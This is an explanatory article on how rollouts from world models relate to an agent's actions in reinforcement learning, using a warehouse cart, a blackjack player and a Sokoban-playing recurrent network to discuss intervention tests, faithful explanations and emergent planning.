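# Post-hoc rollouts and rollouts that choose an agent's actions

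## What a rollout is and how it can bear on an action

In artificial intelligence, a rollout is a sequence of predicted future states, often with rewards, that a program produces by running a model of its surroundings forward in time. Game-playing programs and robot controllers compare rollouts to decide what to do next. Researchers also use rollouts to explain systems that decide in some other way, by training a predictive model alongside the system and displaying the model's predictions. A rollout that a planner evaluated before acting can look identical on a screen to one that an analyst generated afterwards, but only the planner's rollout helped produce the action.

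### States, actions, values and models

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that keeps an internal state, passes it to a policy to get an action, and updates the state when the environment sends back an observation. The policy maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. Each step comes with a numerical reward, and the agent's goal is a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

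A delivery cart carrying a parcel is at a junction in a warehouse. Its state is its position and its load, and it can turn left or right. Each step subtracts 1 point, and delivering the parcel adds 6. The loading bay is two steps away by the left corridor and three by the right, so the return (the sum of rewards to the end of the trip) is 4 for left and 3 for right. These are the values of the two actions under the value function Q(s, a), which gives the expected return of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. A cart that takes the action with the highest value always turns left. A cart that chooses with probabilities from the softmax rule, which weights each action by e raised to its value, turns left 73% of the time.

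The cart can learn from repeated trips that left is worth 4 and right is worth 3, and then act on those two numbers without imagining anything. Its policy is then model-free, meaning that it was learned from experience with no explicit world model and acts without computing explicit rollouts.

A world model is a learned predictor of what follows from a state and an action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning researchers often use the term to mean only a transition function plus a reward predictor, while the broader literature uses it for general-purpose simulators that support counterfactual reasoning. The narrow sense is enough for most of what follows. Many world models predict a latent state, an internal vector that people can't read as an image unless a decoder converts it into one.

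In Murphy's procedure, a rollout starts from a state. The policy picks an action, the model supplies the next state and reward, and these are added to the list. This repeats for as many steps as desired. For the cart, the result is (left, −1, middle of the corridor), then (forward, +5, loading bay), with rewards that sum to 4. The policy picks the imagined actions, so the rollout depends on the policy whether or not the policy uses the rollout.

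Good forecasts can also hide a world model's errors about the effects of actions. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, point out that recorded actions do not isolate the effects of acting, because hidden conditions may influence both the choice and the outcome. If past drivers turned left only on quiet days, a model trained on their trips will wrongly attribute the speed of quiet days to the left corridor.

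### Planning at the junction and planning beforehand

In decision-time planning, the agent uses its world model to choose its current action. As Murphy describes it, the agent searches over possible future trajectories, scores them, takes the first action of the best one, observes what happens and plans again. In background planning, the model generates imaginary trajectories during training, a learning algorithm uses them to improve the policy, and the policy can later act without the model.

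Planning beforehand has the advantage of speed when the agent has to act. An exhaustive forward search takes time proportional to (states × actions)^depth. With three states and two actions, that is 6 at a depth of one and 7,776 at a depth of five, so practical planners sample or prune. Decision-time planning has the advantage, Murphy notes, that the same world model can serve any reward function. If the warehouse puts a penalty on the left corridor for a day, a planning cart can account for it at its next turn, whereas a cart with a fixed policy needs more training.

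*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) adds that policies from background planning tend to be brittle in unfamiliar situations, and that decision-time methods may fall short where rewards are sparse or a game demands long-term strategy. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) found that background planning performed better in the classical versions of the two. In the modern versions, decision-time planning performed as well or better, both when the agent learns its model as it goes and when it transfers to a new task.

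Many systems mix the two. An engineer can run a slow planner, record its choices and train a network to reproduce them, a step known as distillation. The trained network, called an amortized policy, produces a choice in one pass, without planning at every decision. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, uses its search both to choose moves and to train its network.

### Five relations between a rollout and an action

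A post-hoc rollout has the weakest relation to an action. The cart turns left at a junction because its learned values favour left. An engineer then runs a separate world model from that junction, and the rollout shows the parcel arriving at the loading bay. The rollout may be accurate in every detail, but it did not influence the turn because it was produced afterwards.

Rollouts may instead shape the policy during training and play no part when the agent acts. Dreamer, an agent whose policy learns from trajectories imagined in latent space, is a well-known example. Those rollouts affected its behaviour, since different ones would have produced a different policy, but nobody can test that effect by editing a rollout after training.

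Rollouts affect an action most directly when a planner chooses the action by comparing them, which makes them action-selecting rollouts. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes a simple planner that simulates each candidate action for a fixed number of steps, discards those whose predicted path breaks a safety condition, and picks the remaining candidate with the highest predicted goal value. If every candidate breaks the condition, the agent defers.

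A policy network may also receive a rollout as part of its input. The network learns in training how to use this conditioning rollout, and may learn to ignore it. In some designs, the network takes a predicted future and outputs the corresponding action, and no step evaluates alternatives. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) formally distinguishes policies that generate a future typical of their training data and decode the associated action from policies that compare candidate actions using their predicted consequences and a utility function. Some world action models, which are robot policies built on video generators, work by decoding.

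Finally, a network may do something equivalent to planning without any separate model or visible rollout. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for this. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. An experimenter who wants to edit such a network's plan must first find it in the network's internal activations, because there is no list of future states to edit.

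### Changing the imagined future

An experimenter can find out which relation holds by changing the rollout, keeping the observation fixed, and measuring how the action probabilities change. Let o be the observation, τ the original rollout, τ′ the altered one, and π(a | o, τ) the probability of action a given o and τ. The size of the change is half the sum, over all actions, of |π(a | o, τ) − π(a | o, τ′)|. It is 0 if altering the rollout made no difference and 1 if it moved all the probability to actions that previously had none.

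Suppose the cart's planner predicts a return of 4 for left and 3 for right, and the experimenter changes the 4 to a 2, as if a pallet had added two steps to the left corridor. The planner now turns right, and the measure is 1. In the softmax version, the probability of left falls from 73% to 27%, and the measure is 0.46. If the experimenter makes the same edit in a post-hoc rollout for the model-free cart, the cart still turns left because its own learned value for left is still 4. The rollout originally predicted the same value, but it had no effect on the turn.

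| Relation | What the experimenter changes | Effect on the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Made afterwards | The 4 in the explanation becomes 2 | None |
| Shaped training only | The 4 in a stored training rollout becomes 2, after training has ended | None without retraining |
| Compared by a planner | The planner's prediction for left falls from 4 to 2 | The cart turns right |
| Read by a policy network | The network's input shows a blocked left corridor | Depends on what the network learned |
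| Computed implicitly | The activations that encode the expected outcome | Depends on whether later layers use them |

The change can take three forms. Removing the rollout shows whether the agent needs one at all, though a pure planner can't choose an action without rollouts and so needs a fallback. Replacing it with a rollout from another situation keeps the form of the input realistic but makes its content wrong. Altering a single predicted quantity, such as the return for left, shows which part of the rollout matters. These choices affect the answer. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reviews evidence that the results of interventions inside neural networks depend on the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution, and that researchers often don't state these choices.

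The size of the change also matters, so it is safer to try several sizes. If the experimenter had lowered the 4 only to 3.5, the planner would still have turned left, and a careless reader would have concluded that it ignores its rollouts. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) similarly argues that deleting part of a network gives only one point on a curve, which is not enough to distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion.

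A simpler experiment is to train one policy with access to rollouts and another without, then compare their scores. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such comparisons in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, but concluded that the comparisons could not settle whether the generated future affects actions at run time, because the policies had been trained separately. They therefore altered the generated future inside a single trained policy and left the current camera frame unchanged.

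### When another route gives the same action

A null result does not prove that the rollout had no effect on the action. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a stock example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks shatter it together. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the related case of preemption, one cause produces the effect and keeps a second from acting.

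Suppose the cart has a habit as well as a planner. The habit adds a bonus from past trips, 3 for left and 0 for right, to each predicted return, so left scores 7 and right scores 3. Lowering the predicted 4 to 2 brings left down to 5, and the cart still turns left. Mueller recommends adding a cause where it was absent as well as removing it where it was present. Raising the prediction for right from 3 to 8 makes the cart turn right, which shows that the rollout was part of the decision. Measuring probabilities can also reveal the rollout's effect when the action stays the same. Under softmax, lowering the 4 to 2 reduces the probability of left from 98% to 88%. Mueller concedes that causes in neural networks usually add up in this way, and that nobody had yet shown true simultaneous overdetermination in large language models.

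*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found backup routes in a real network, the early language model GPT-2-small. The model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. When the experimenters removed the components that normally supply the name, other components took over, and the model's preference for the correct name largely survived. When they also froze those backups at their outputs from the intact network, the preference fell by 0.57. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) takes the idea of freezing from Joseph Halpern's work on causation, which holds part of the situation fixed while the suspected cause changes. For the cart, this means setting the habit bonus to 0 before editing the rollout. The scores are then 4 and 3, and lowering the 4 to a 2 changes which way the cart turns.

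### When the altered rollout is merely strange

The opposite error is to attribute an observed effect to the content of the rollout. A network that has never received a scrambled future may behave erratically when given one, even if it makes no use of ordinary futures. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common ways of editing a network's internal state often push it outside the range it naturally occupies. Its simplest proof uses a disc in which every natural state lies within distance r of the centre. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a point on the right edge with the vertical coordinate of a point on the top edge gives a state at distance r√2, which is outside the disc even though both coordinates came from natural states.

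The same can happen when an experimenter pairs today's observation with yesterday's rollout. Each is ordinary alone, but the network may never have seen them together. Averaging rollouts carries the same risk, because the average of a left-hand and a right-hand rollout puts the cart inside the wall between the corridors.

Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless when it does not affect what the later layers compute, and pernicious when it activates pathways that are inactive in normal use. A pernicious departure can even produce the behaviour the experimenter predicted. Researchers still disagree about how often this happens, according to the literature review in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026).

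Controls can narrow the doubt. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) edited a language model's internal state and made the same edits at a neighbouring position as a control. The edits moved the state by comparable amounts at both positions but had markedly different effects on the model's stated confidence, so strangeness alone could not account for the result. In separate interventions, Tang and colleagues added noise that preserved the mean and variance of the generated future, and reversed its order in time. The noise changed actions far less than the reversal did. An experimenter with the cart could compare the effect of repainting the walls in the imagined corridor with the effect of moving the pallet. An explicit planner hardly needs such precautions, since it uses only the predicted returns, and a return of 2 is as ordinary an input as a return of 4.

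### Faithful, plausible and predictive explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that led to the model's output. Their example is a text generator that learns from human-written explanations to justify another model's decisions. Its explanations will tend to be plausible, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. Much the same is true of rollouts from a separately trained world model that are used to illustrate a finished policy.

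A rollout can be accurate about the task without explaining the agent's action. According to *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by a different line of reasoning. For example, a rollout may correctly show that the left corridor is shorter, but if the cart turns left because it learned to follow a yellow line on the floor, the rollout does not explain why it turned.

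A post-hoc rollout can predict the cart's next ten moves without error, because the cart's own policy picks the imagined actions and a good world model will reproduce the cart's behaviour. Scrambling the policy's weights would change the rollout too, so the rollout depends on the policy. For the rollout to explain why the cart turned left, the policy's choice would have to depend on the rollout. Bush and colleagues tested prediction and causation separately. They first showed that they could read an agent's future moves from its activations, and then intervened on those activations to see whether the moves changed.

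Faithfulness also comes in degrees, and researchers have no direct measure of it. They rely on proxies with different assumptions, whose results can vary across tasks and models (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the minimum is a check that could refute the explanation. Editing the rollout is such a check, unlike asking viewers whether the rollout makes sense to them.

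### Predictions that improve the decision

Wang and colleagues set a further standard for world models in September 2026. They call a model "actionable" if its predictions change a decision and the new decision has higher expected success than one made without them, given the same history, controller and computing budget. The lower levels are "controllable" models, which respond correctly to changes of action, and "plausible" ones, which predict futures consistent with the observed history. They use "plausible" for a prediction's fit with the world, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg use it for the effect on a reader.

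The criterion is stricter than faithfulness in that a rollout can faithfully explain an action and still fail it. Suppose the planner wrongly predicts a pallet in the left corridor, scores left at 2 and turns right for a return of 3, while the habit alone would have turned left and earned 4. The rollout caused the turn and explains it faithfully, but it made the outcome worse. The criterion is also looser than faithfulness, because it covers decisions other than the choice of an action. Wang and colleagues include policy updates, the ranking of policies and the selection of training data. Rollouts that the cart used only in training can therefore qualify if the resulting policy does better than one trained without them on the same budget.

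## A blackjack player explained by simulation after the fact

In blackjack, a player draws cards to get a total as close as possible to 21. The player can hit (take another card) or stick (end their turn and start the dealer's). A total above 21 is a bust and loses the hand. Face cards count as 10, and an ace counts as 1 or 11. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, trained a program on a simplified version with an endless supply of cards. The program used Q-learning, a model-free method, so it had no model of the deck. It stored one value for each action in each state and adjusted it after every move. After 500,000 hands, it could play by looking up its total and the dealer's visible card and taking the action with the higher value.

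Someone looking for the reason the program hit on 12 will find two numbers in its table. A rollout run afterwards can show which totals might follow.

### From logged hands to an imagined one

The analyst first lets the finished policy play and records each state, action, next state and reward. Some of the moves should be random, because a player that always sticks on 18 leaves no record of what happens after a hit on 18. The analyst then fits a transition model to the log, which for blackjack only requires counting how often each outcome occurs. Four of the thirteen ranks are worth 10, so about 31% of hits on 12 (with no ace counted as 11) go bust, and the model uses that frequency as the probability of going bust. For a robot or a video game, a neural network would replace the counts.

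The analyst can now produce a rollout, with the finished policy choosing each action and the transition model supplying each new total. In one simulated hand, the player might hit on 7, hit again on 12, and stick on 20.

Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) describe an early version of this method in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*. Their example is an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. If the rules of the environment are not available, they propose training a separate transition model. The simulation follows the most probable transition at each step, and classifiers translate the resulting states into descriptions such as being next to a wall. A template turns these into a first-person sentence about what "I" will mostly do and what good and bad outcomes will follow. The agent's training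 used only the original states, actions and rewards, although the wording suggests that the agent consulted this forecast.

A user can also ask why the agent did not do something else, such as go right until it meets a wall and then go up. To answer, the analyst builds a second policy from the sum Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a). Q_t holds the agent's learned values, and Q_I adds enough value to the user's preferred moves for the second policy to choose them. This bonus shrinks with distance d from the current state, by the factor e^(−(d/σ)²). It falls to 37% at a distance of σ and nearly to zero at 3σ, where the second policy goes back to following the learned one. The analyst simulates both policies and reports the consequences that occur only under the learned one.

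Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which better helped them understand the agent. They tended to prefer explanations that covered the whole strategy and gave a lot of information. The survey did not test whether the explanations were correct, so these preferences are evidence only of how plausible people found them.

Comparing two simulated policies also can't show what would have happened in a particular hand. Suppose the program sticks on 12 and the dealer then draws a ten. That ten would have bust the program if it had hit, but the transition model still gives a bust probability of 31%. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that models trained only on what happened cannot, on their own, predict the result of another action under the same hidden disturbance, however much data they have. Its remedy is to take the observed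 outcome and add the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions. In four simulators, this raised the share of variance explained from 38–46% to 86–96%.

### A causal chain for a lunar lander

A list of predicted states does not show which of them depended on the action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) addressed this with a causal model learned while a model-free agent was being trained. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) write in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* that human experts had to supply the structure of that model. Their own method infers the structure from data.

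Their post-hoc case is a simulated lunar lander with two throttles and a previously trained policy. They ran the policy with some noise to collect 150,000 samples. They linked an input variable to an output variable only if a statistical test found the two still related after accounting for all the other inputs. They then trained neural networks to predict each variable from its causes. To explain an action, they simulate the most likely trajectory with the model and the policy, then use a search to trace the links from the action to the rewards. One four-step chain runs from the throttles to the lander's velocities, then to its angle and its distance from the target.

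The test found no causes for whether the lander had come to rest. Yu and colleagues say the policy gave too few opportunities to reveal them, and conclude that resting is not an important consideration in the policy. The result supports their explanation better than their conclusion, because a reward for coming to rest could have shaped the policy during training even if the samples collected later contain too few examples for the test.

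The causal model for a task from the game StarCraft II had a similar gap, with no link from the number of workers to income. Human players know that more workers bring in more money, but the agent had rarely tried building them. Unlike the lander's policy, which was finished before its causal model existed, the StarCraft II policy had learned from the model's simulated data, so the gap could have affected its behaviour as well as the explanation.

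### Forecasts for each step without a rollout

Following only the most likely transition can produce an absurd explanation. After a hit on 12, nine ranks lead to nine different totals, each with a probability of 1 in 13, while the four ranks worth 10 all lead to a bust, which has a probability of 4 in 13. A bust is therefore the most likely next state, so a rollout meant to explain the hit would show the program losing, although 69% of such hits are safe.

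Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, criticise van der Waa and colleagues for relying on this single trajectory and for needing a fully known model of the environment. The second criticism is mistaken, because the 2018 paper allows for a learned model. That paper also mentions replacing the single trajectory with a Markov chain, which would keep the other possible transitions.

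Ruggeri and colleagues instead learn a separate forecast for each future step, which gives the probability that an event such as a bust happens exactly h steps after the action being explained. For a hit on 12, the probability of a bust would be 31% on the first card and lower on later ones. The method learns these forecasts directly from recorded transitions, without running a dynamics model forward, and they cover the whole range of outcomes. Errors can still spread, because the method builds each longer forecast on a shorter one. The forecasts are post-hoc in the same way as a rollout, since the policy does not use them.

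### Where errors enter and how they multiply

Sometimes an analyst can observe an agent but not query it. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this case. It sorts observed states into a few human-readable categories, then uses the record to estimate how often the agent takes each action in each category and what happens next. The estimated action frequencies form a surrogate, a stand-in for the real policy. If a category contains hands of both 12 and 16, the surrogate gives the same chance of a hit for both, even if the real program always hits on 12 and always sticks on 16.

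The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is fidelity, which *ReShap* (2026) defines as the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the original choose the same action. Even at 95% fidelity, disagreements become likely over a long rollout. If each step carries an independent 5% chance of disagreement, the chance of agreement on every step is 0.95^10, or about 60%, over ten steps and 36% over twenty. If the transition model also gets 5% of next states wrong, the chance of an entirely correct ten-step rollout falls to 36%. Blackjack hands are short, and at 95% fidelity the surrogate matches the original on three decisions in a row 86% of the time.

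The independence assumption is a simplification. Some disagreements are harmless because both actions lead to similar states, but others take the rollout into states that the original policy seldom visits, where the measured 95% no longer applies. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) try to limit this drift when they turn policies into readable rules. They group the visited states into clusters, sample new states around the centres with random noise, and record the original policy's action in each. The rules are therefore also based on states slightly off the usual path.

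An analyst who can query the real policy at every step avoids the surrogate's errors. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) queries the real policy to produce a different kind of explanation. It finds the connected set of nearby states in which the policy takes the same action, and the smallest change of state that would change that action. If the program hit on 12, the search might find that it would have stuck on 13. This explanation doesn't rely on a transition model, which could be wrong, but it also doesn't show what would happen after the action.

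Querying the real policy does not help when the transition model produces an impossible state. Suppose a faulty model lets a hand continue at a total of 23. If the table has a row for 23, training never updated it, so both action values are still at their starting point and the choice between them is arbitrary. A neural network would also return an action for 23. In either case, the rollout would continue with an action that came from the policy but gives no information about how it plays.

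### Two routes that both return 2

Yau and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They claim to prove that no post-hoc method can recover an agent's "intended outcome" in an environment with more than one optimal policy. The proof uses a small chain of states. An episode starts at s0, where action a0 leads to s1 and action a1 leads to s2, both with a reward of 0. At s1, a0 gives a reward of 2 and a1 gives 1. At s2, these rewards are swapped. The episode ends after this second action. The best return from s0 is 2 by either route, so an analyst who knows only the state's value, V(s0) = 2, can't tell which route the agent will take.

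This proves a weaker result than the theorem. An analyst usually has the whole Q-table and can see which action the agent took. If it took a0, the known dynamics lead to s1, where the table gives 2 for a0 and 1 for a1. A greedy agent, one that always takes the action with the highest value, will therefore take a0 again and collect 2. Before the agent has moved, the analyst can't tell which route it will take, because the actions at s0 are tied, unless the analyst knows how the program breaks ties. An analyst with the table and the dynamics can also simulate both actions and compare the results, contrary to Yau and colleagues' further claim that nobody can work out which future states would differ if the agent took another action.

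Simulation can't recover the experience that produced a value. Suppose a faulty switch sent the agent to s2 on half of its a0 moves during training, and engineers repaired it afterwards. The value of a0 at s0 would still be 2, because s2 is also worth 2. A simulation of the repaired chain would pass only through s1, although about half the evidence for the value came from s2. Yau and colleagues have this kind of evidence in mind when they describe their explanations as a sum of past events, weighted by the importance each had in learning the values. A finished Q-table doesn't contain that information, even when it is enough to predict every move.

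### Recording expected visits during training

Their solution is to collect the information while the agent learns. For each state and action, the program keeps what they call a belief map, H(s, a). It lists every state-action pair along with the number of times the agent can expect to visit that pair after taking action a in state s. Whenever Q-learning updates a value, the program updates the map in the same way:

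Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a* is the action with the highest value in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later steps. The term 1(s, a) is a list with a 1 for the current pair and 0 for all others, so the second line adds a visit where the first adds a reward. A map is consistent with the value if H(s, a)·R = Q(s, a), where R lists the reward for each pair. The dot product multiplies each expected number of visits by its reward and adds the results.

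Take α = 0.5 and γ = 1, with every entry at zero. On a first trip through s1, the value of a0 at s1 rises to 1, half of the reward of 2, and its map records half a visit to that pair. On the second trip, the value of a0 at s0 rises to 0.5. Its map now holds 0.75 of a visit to (s0, a0) and 0.25 of a visit to (s1, a0), and 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 is also 0.5. After many trips by both routes, the maps settle at these numbers:

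| State and action | Reward | H(s0, a0) | H(s0, a1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0, a0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| s0, a1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| s1, a0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| s1, a1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s2, a0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s2, a1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of visits × reward | | 2 | 2 |

The two actions have equal values but different maps. With the faulty switch, the map for a0 would hold about half a visit to (s1, a0) and half a visit to (s2, a1), which also gives 2. A map can therefore satisfy the consistency condition and still be wrong about the future states. The matching update rule makes the maps trustworthy. Yau and colleagues prove by induction that if H and Q both start at zero, every update keeps them consistent.

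That proof does not carry over to deep Q-learning, where neural networks replace the tables. Yau and colleagues point out that the networks start from random weights, so the values and maps disagree before the first update and the induction has no starting point. Later updates can also make them disagree, because training a network on one state changes its output for many others and nothing keeps the two networks in step. In a taxi-driving task, the deep network's maps were fuzzier than those from the tables but showed similar routes. Yau and colleagues warn that the wrong intention could be attributed to an agent of this kind.

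Unlike a rollout, a belief map doesn't preserve the order of visits, because it adds them up over time. A full set of maps is also large, with 324 × 324 entries (about 105,000) for a pole-balancing task with 162 states and two actions. Deleting H after training would not change how the blackjack program plays, and the same is true of a post-hoc rollout.

### A player trained on too few hands

Yau and colleagues compared belief maps with forward simulation for a hand in which the dealer shows 5 and the player holds 7. One program had trained well, and another had learned only from a small, fixed replay buffer, a store of past moves that is reused in training. The second program stuck too early. Its belief map showed an exaggerated expectation of going bust after a hit, but the forward simulation did not. No single card can take a 7 past 21, so the busts in the map must come from later hits.

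An invented example shows how a simulation can differ from the belief map. Suppose the buffer contains ten hits on 12, six of which went bust. The learned value of hitting on 12 then reflects a 60% risk of going bust, so the program sticks. A simulation with the real deck correctly shows it sticking. If the analyst forces a hit, the simulation gives the true risk of 31%, which makes it hard to understand why the program sticks, whereas the belief map contains the 60% estimate that led to that choice.

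An analyst who had kept the buffer could find the same figure by fitting a transition model to it, so a belief map isn't necessary, but some record from training is. A transition model fitted to the agent's training data can show why it learned to act as it does, whereas one fitted to real play predicts what will happen to the agent.

The pole-balancing task produced a different kind of mismatch. The agent saw only coarse categories of position and speed, while the simulator used exact numbers. Restarting the simulation from the same point produced the same trajectory every time. The belief map, however, spread its expected visits over many states because the agent could not tell similar starting points apart.

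### Extracting a transition model from an agent's choices

All these methods use a transition model or a belief map in addition to the policy. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some agents, an analyst can extract a transition model from the policy alone. These agents receive a goal together with the state. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action there, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

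The environment must be finite and fully observed, with fixed transition probabilities, at least two actions, and a way to get from any state to any other. The agent must choose actions deterministically, and its chance of success on every goal up to depth n must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is the maximum failure rate.

The extraction works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a blackjack player can pursue such goals over a long series of hands, and an analyst wants to know the chance of going bust from a hit on 12. The player can achieve its goal by opening with a hit and then going bust on at most k of its next ten hits on 12, or by opening with a stick and then going bust on more than k of them. Its opening move shows which alternative it is more likely to achieve. The true probability of going bust is 4/13, so the chance of at most two busts in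 ten hits is 36% and the chance of at most three is 63%. A perfect player therefore opens with a stick when k is 2 and with a hit when k is 3. From this switch, the analyst can estimate the probability at about three in ten, or 0.3.

If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), a goal of ten hits has depth 21. At that depth, the bound is 0.15 for a player that always does as well as possible (δ = 0) and 0.21 for one with δ = 0.5. At a depth of 201 and δ = 0, the bound falls to 0.05. At a depth of 1, the formula gives no bound. Richens and colleagues prove separately that if an agent is optimal only for goals that must be met immediately after its first action, its policy contains no information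 about the transition probabilities.

They tested a simplified version of the algorithm on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The extracted model's average error still fell at roughly the bound's 1/√n rate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Cifuentes has since extended the theorem to partly observed environments and to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half.

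The theorem does not cover the blackjack program of Yau and colleagues, because the program learned one fixed objective and accepts no other goals. The theorem also concerns the real transition probabilities rather than the agent's mistaken ones. However, Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm returns the agent's own model if the agent is nearly optimal according to that model. For a goal-directed player whose model gave a 60% risk of going bust when hitting on 12, the algorithm would then return an estimate near 60%.

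Even a perfect extraction would not show that the agent runs rollouts. Richens and colleagues state that they prove a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their algorithm uses only the goals and states given to the agent and the actions it returns. Suppose one program plans each move with rollouts, and an engineer copies all its choices into a lookup table. The algorithm will extract the same transition probabilities from both, although the table runs no rollouts. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to examine what each program computes between receiving a state and producing an action.

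## A Sokoban network that plans without an explicit model

Several research groups have done this kind of analysis on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The network has no explicit world model and produces no explicit rollouts, but its activations contain a route for the boxes, and editing that route changes what the agent does.

### Why Sokoban demands planning

In Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right through a grid of walls and floor. Stepping into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free, and the player wins by getting every box onto a target. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner that isn't a target stays there and the level becomes unsolvable. *SokoBench* (2026) notes that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that, in general, it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially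 with the problem's size.

The usual research version of Sokoban has an 8×8 playing area, four boxes, four targets and a limit of 120 moves. A program generates the levels at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising them.

### Nine layers of computation for each move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on Sokoban. A ConvLSTM is a layer with a memory laid out like the board. Each square has its own list of numbers (32 in the networks discussed here), and each update mainly combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbours, so information spreads from square to square. Each layer also receives a summary of the whole board, which helps information spread.

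The main version, DRC(3,3), stacks three of these layers and runs the stack three times before every move, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run is called a tick. A final network turns the memory into action probabilities and an estimate of the expected return. The memory also carries over to the next move.

The training was model-free. The agent received rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, received a small penalty for each step, and never had to predict the next board. After a billion steps, it solved 99% of unseen levels. When trained on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the ones it had trained on. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer and one tick.

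### Extra time before the first move

Guez and colleagues also made trained agents wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board stayed the same, so the agents gained only more time to compute, yet they solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A network that maps each board directly to a move would have gained nothing from seeing the same board again, whereas a search can use the extra time to look further ahead.

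This suggests that the network plans, but extra ticks could also help with other slow calculations, such as working out which squares the player can reach. So Bush and colleagues looked inside the network.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, retrained DRC and studied how it used extra time. The agent solved some levels only when it was given six waiting steps. On these levels, without the waiting steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, despite the penalty for each step. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with a pause of equal length, in at least 60% of levels the agent's next 30 or more moves were the same as those it had made after the circle.

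Such a circle changes the network's memory but leaves the board as it was, so a rollout of board positions would make the circle look like wasted effort.

### Reading a plan with a linear probe

Bush and colleagues looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can take five values (up, down, left, right and never), and the correct one is known only after the episode ends.

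They trained linear probes to predict these answers from g, the list of activations at the square. A probe has a list of weights w_k for each answer k, computes the scores w_k · g, and predicts the answer with the highest score. Suppose g has only two numbers, (2, 0), and the weights are (1, 2) for "right" and (2, −1) for "never". The scores are 2 and 4, so the probe predicts that the agent will never push a box off this square.

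A powerful probe could compute a plan itself, and researchers could then wrongly attribute that plan to the network. These probes had only 160 weights, and similar probes trained on the raw board did far worse. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* takes a related precaution.

The probe in that 2026 paper decodes routes from a language model navigating a grid. It predicts every step at once, so its later predictions cannot build on its earlier ones.

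The predictions for all squares form a map of arrows, which usually link boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues treat this map as the agent's plan. When they made the agent wait for five steps (15 ticks), the map became steadily better at predicting what the agent would later do.

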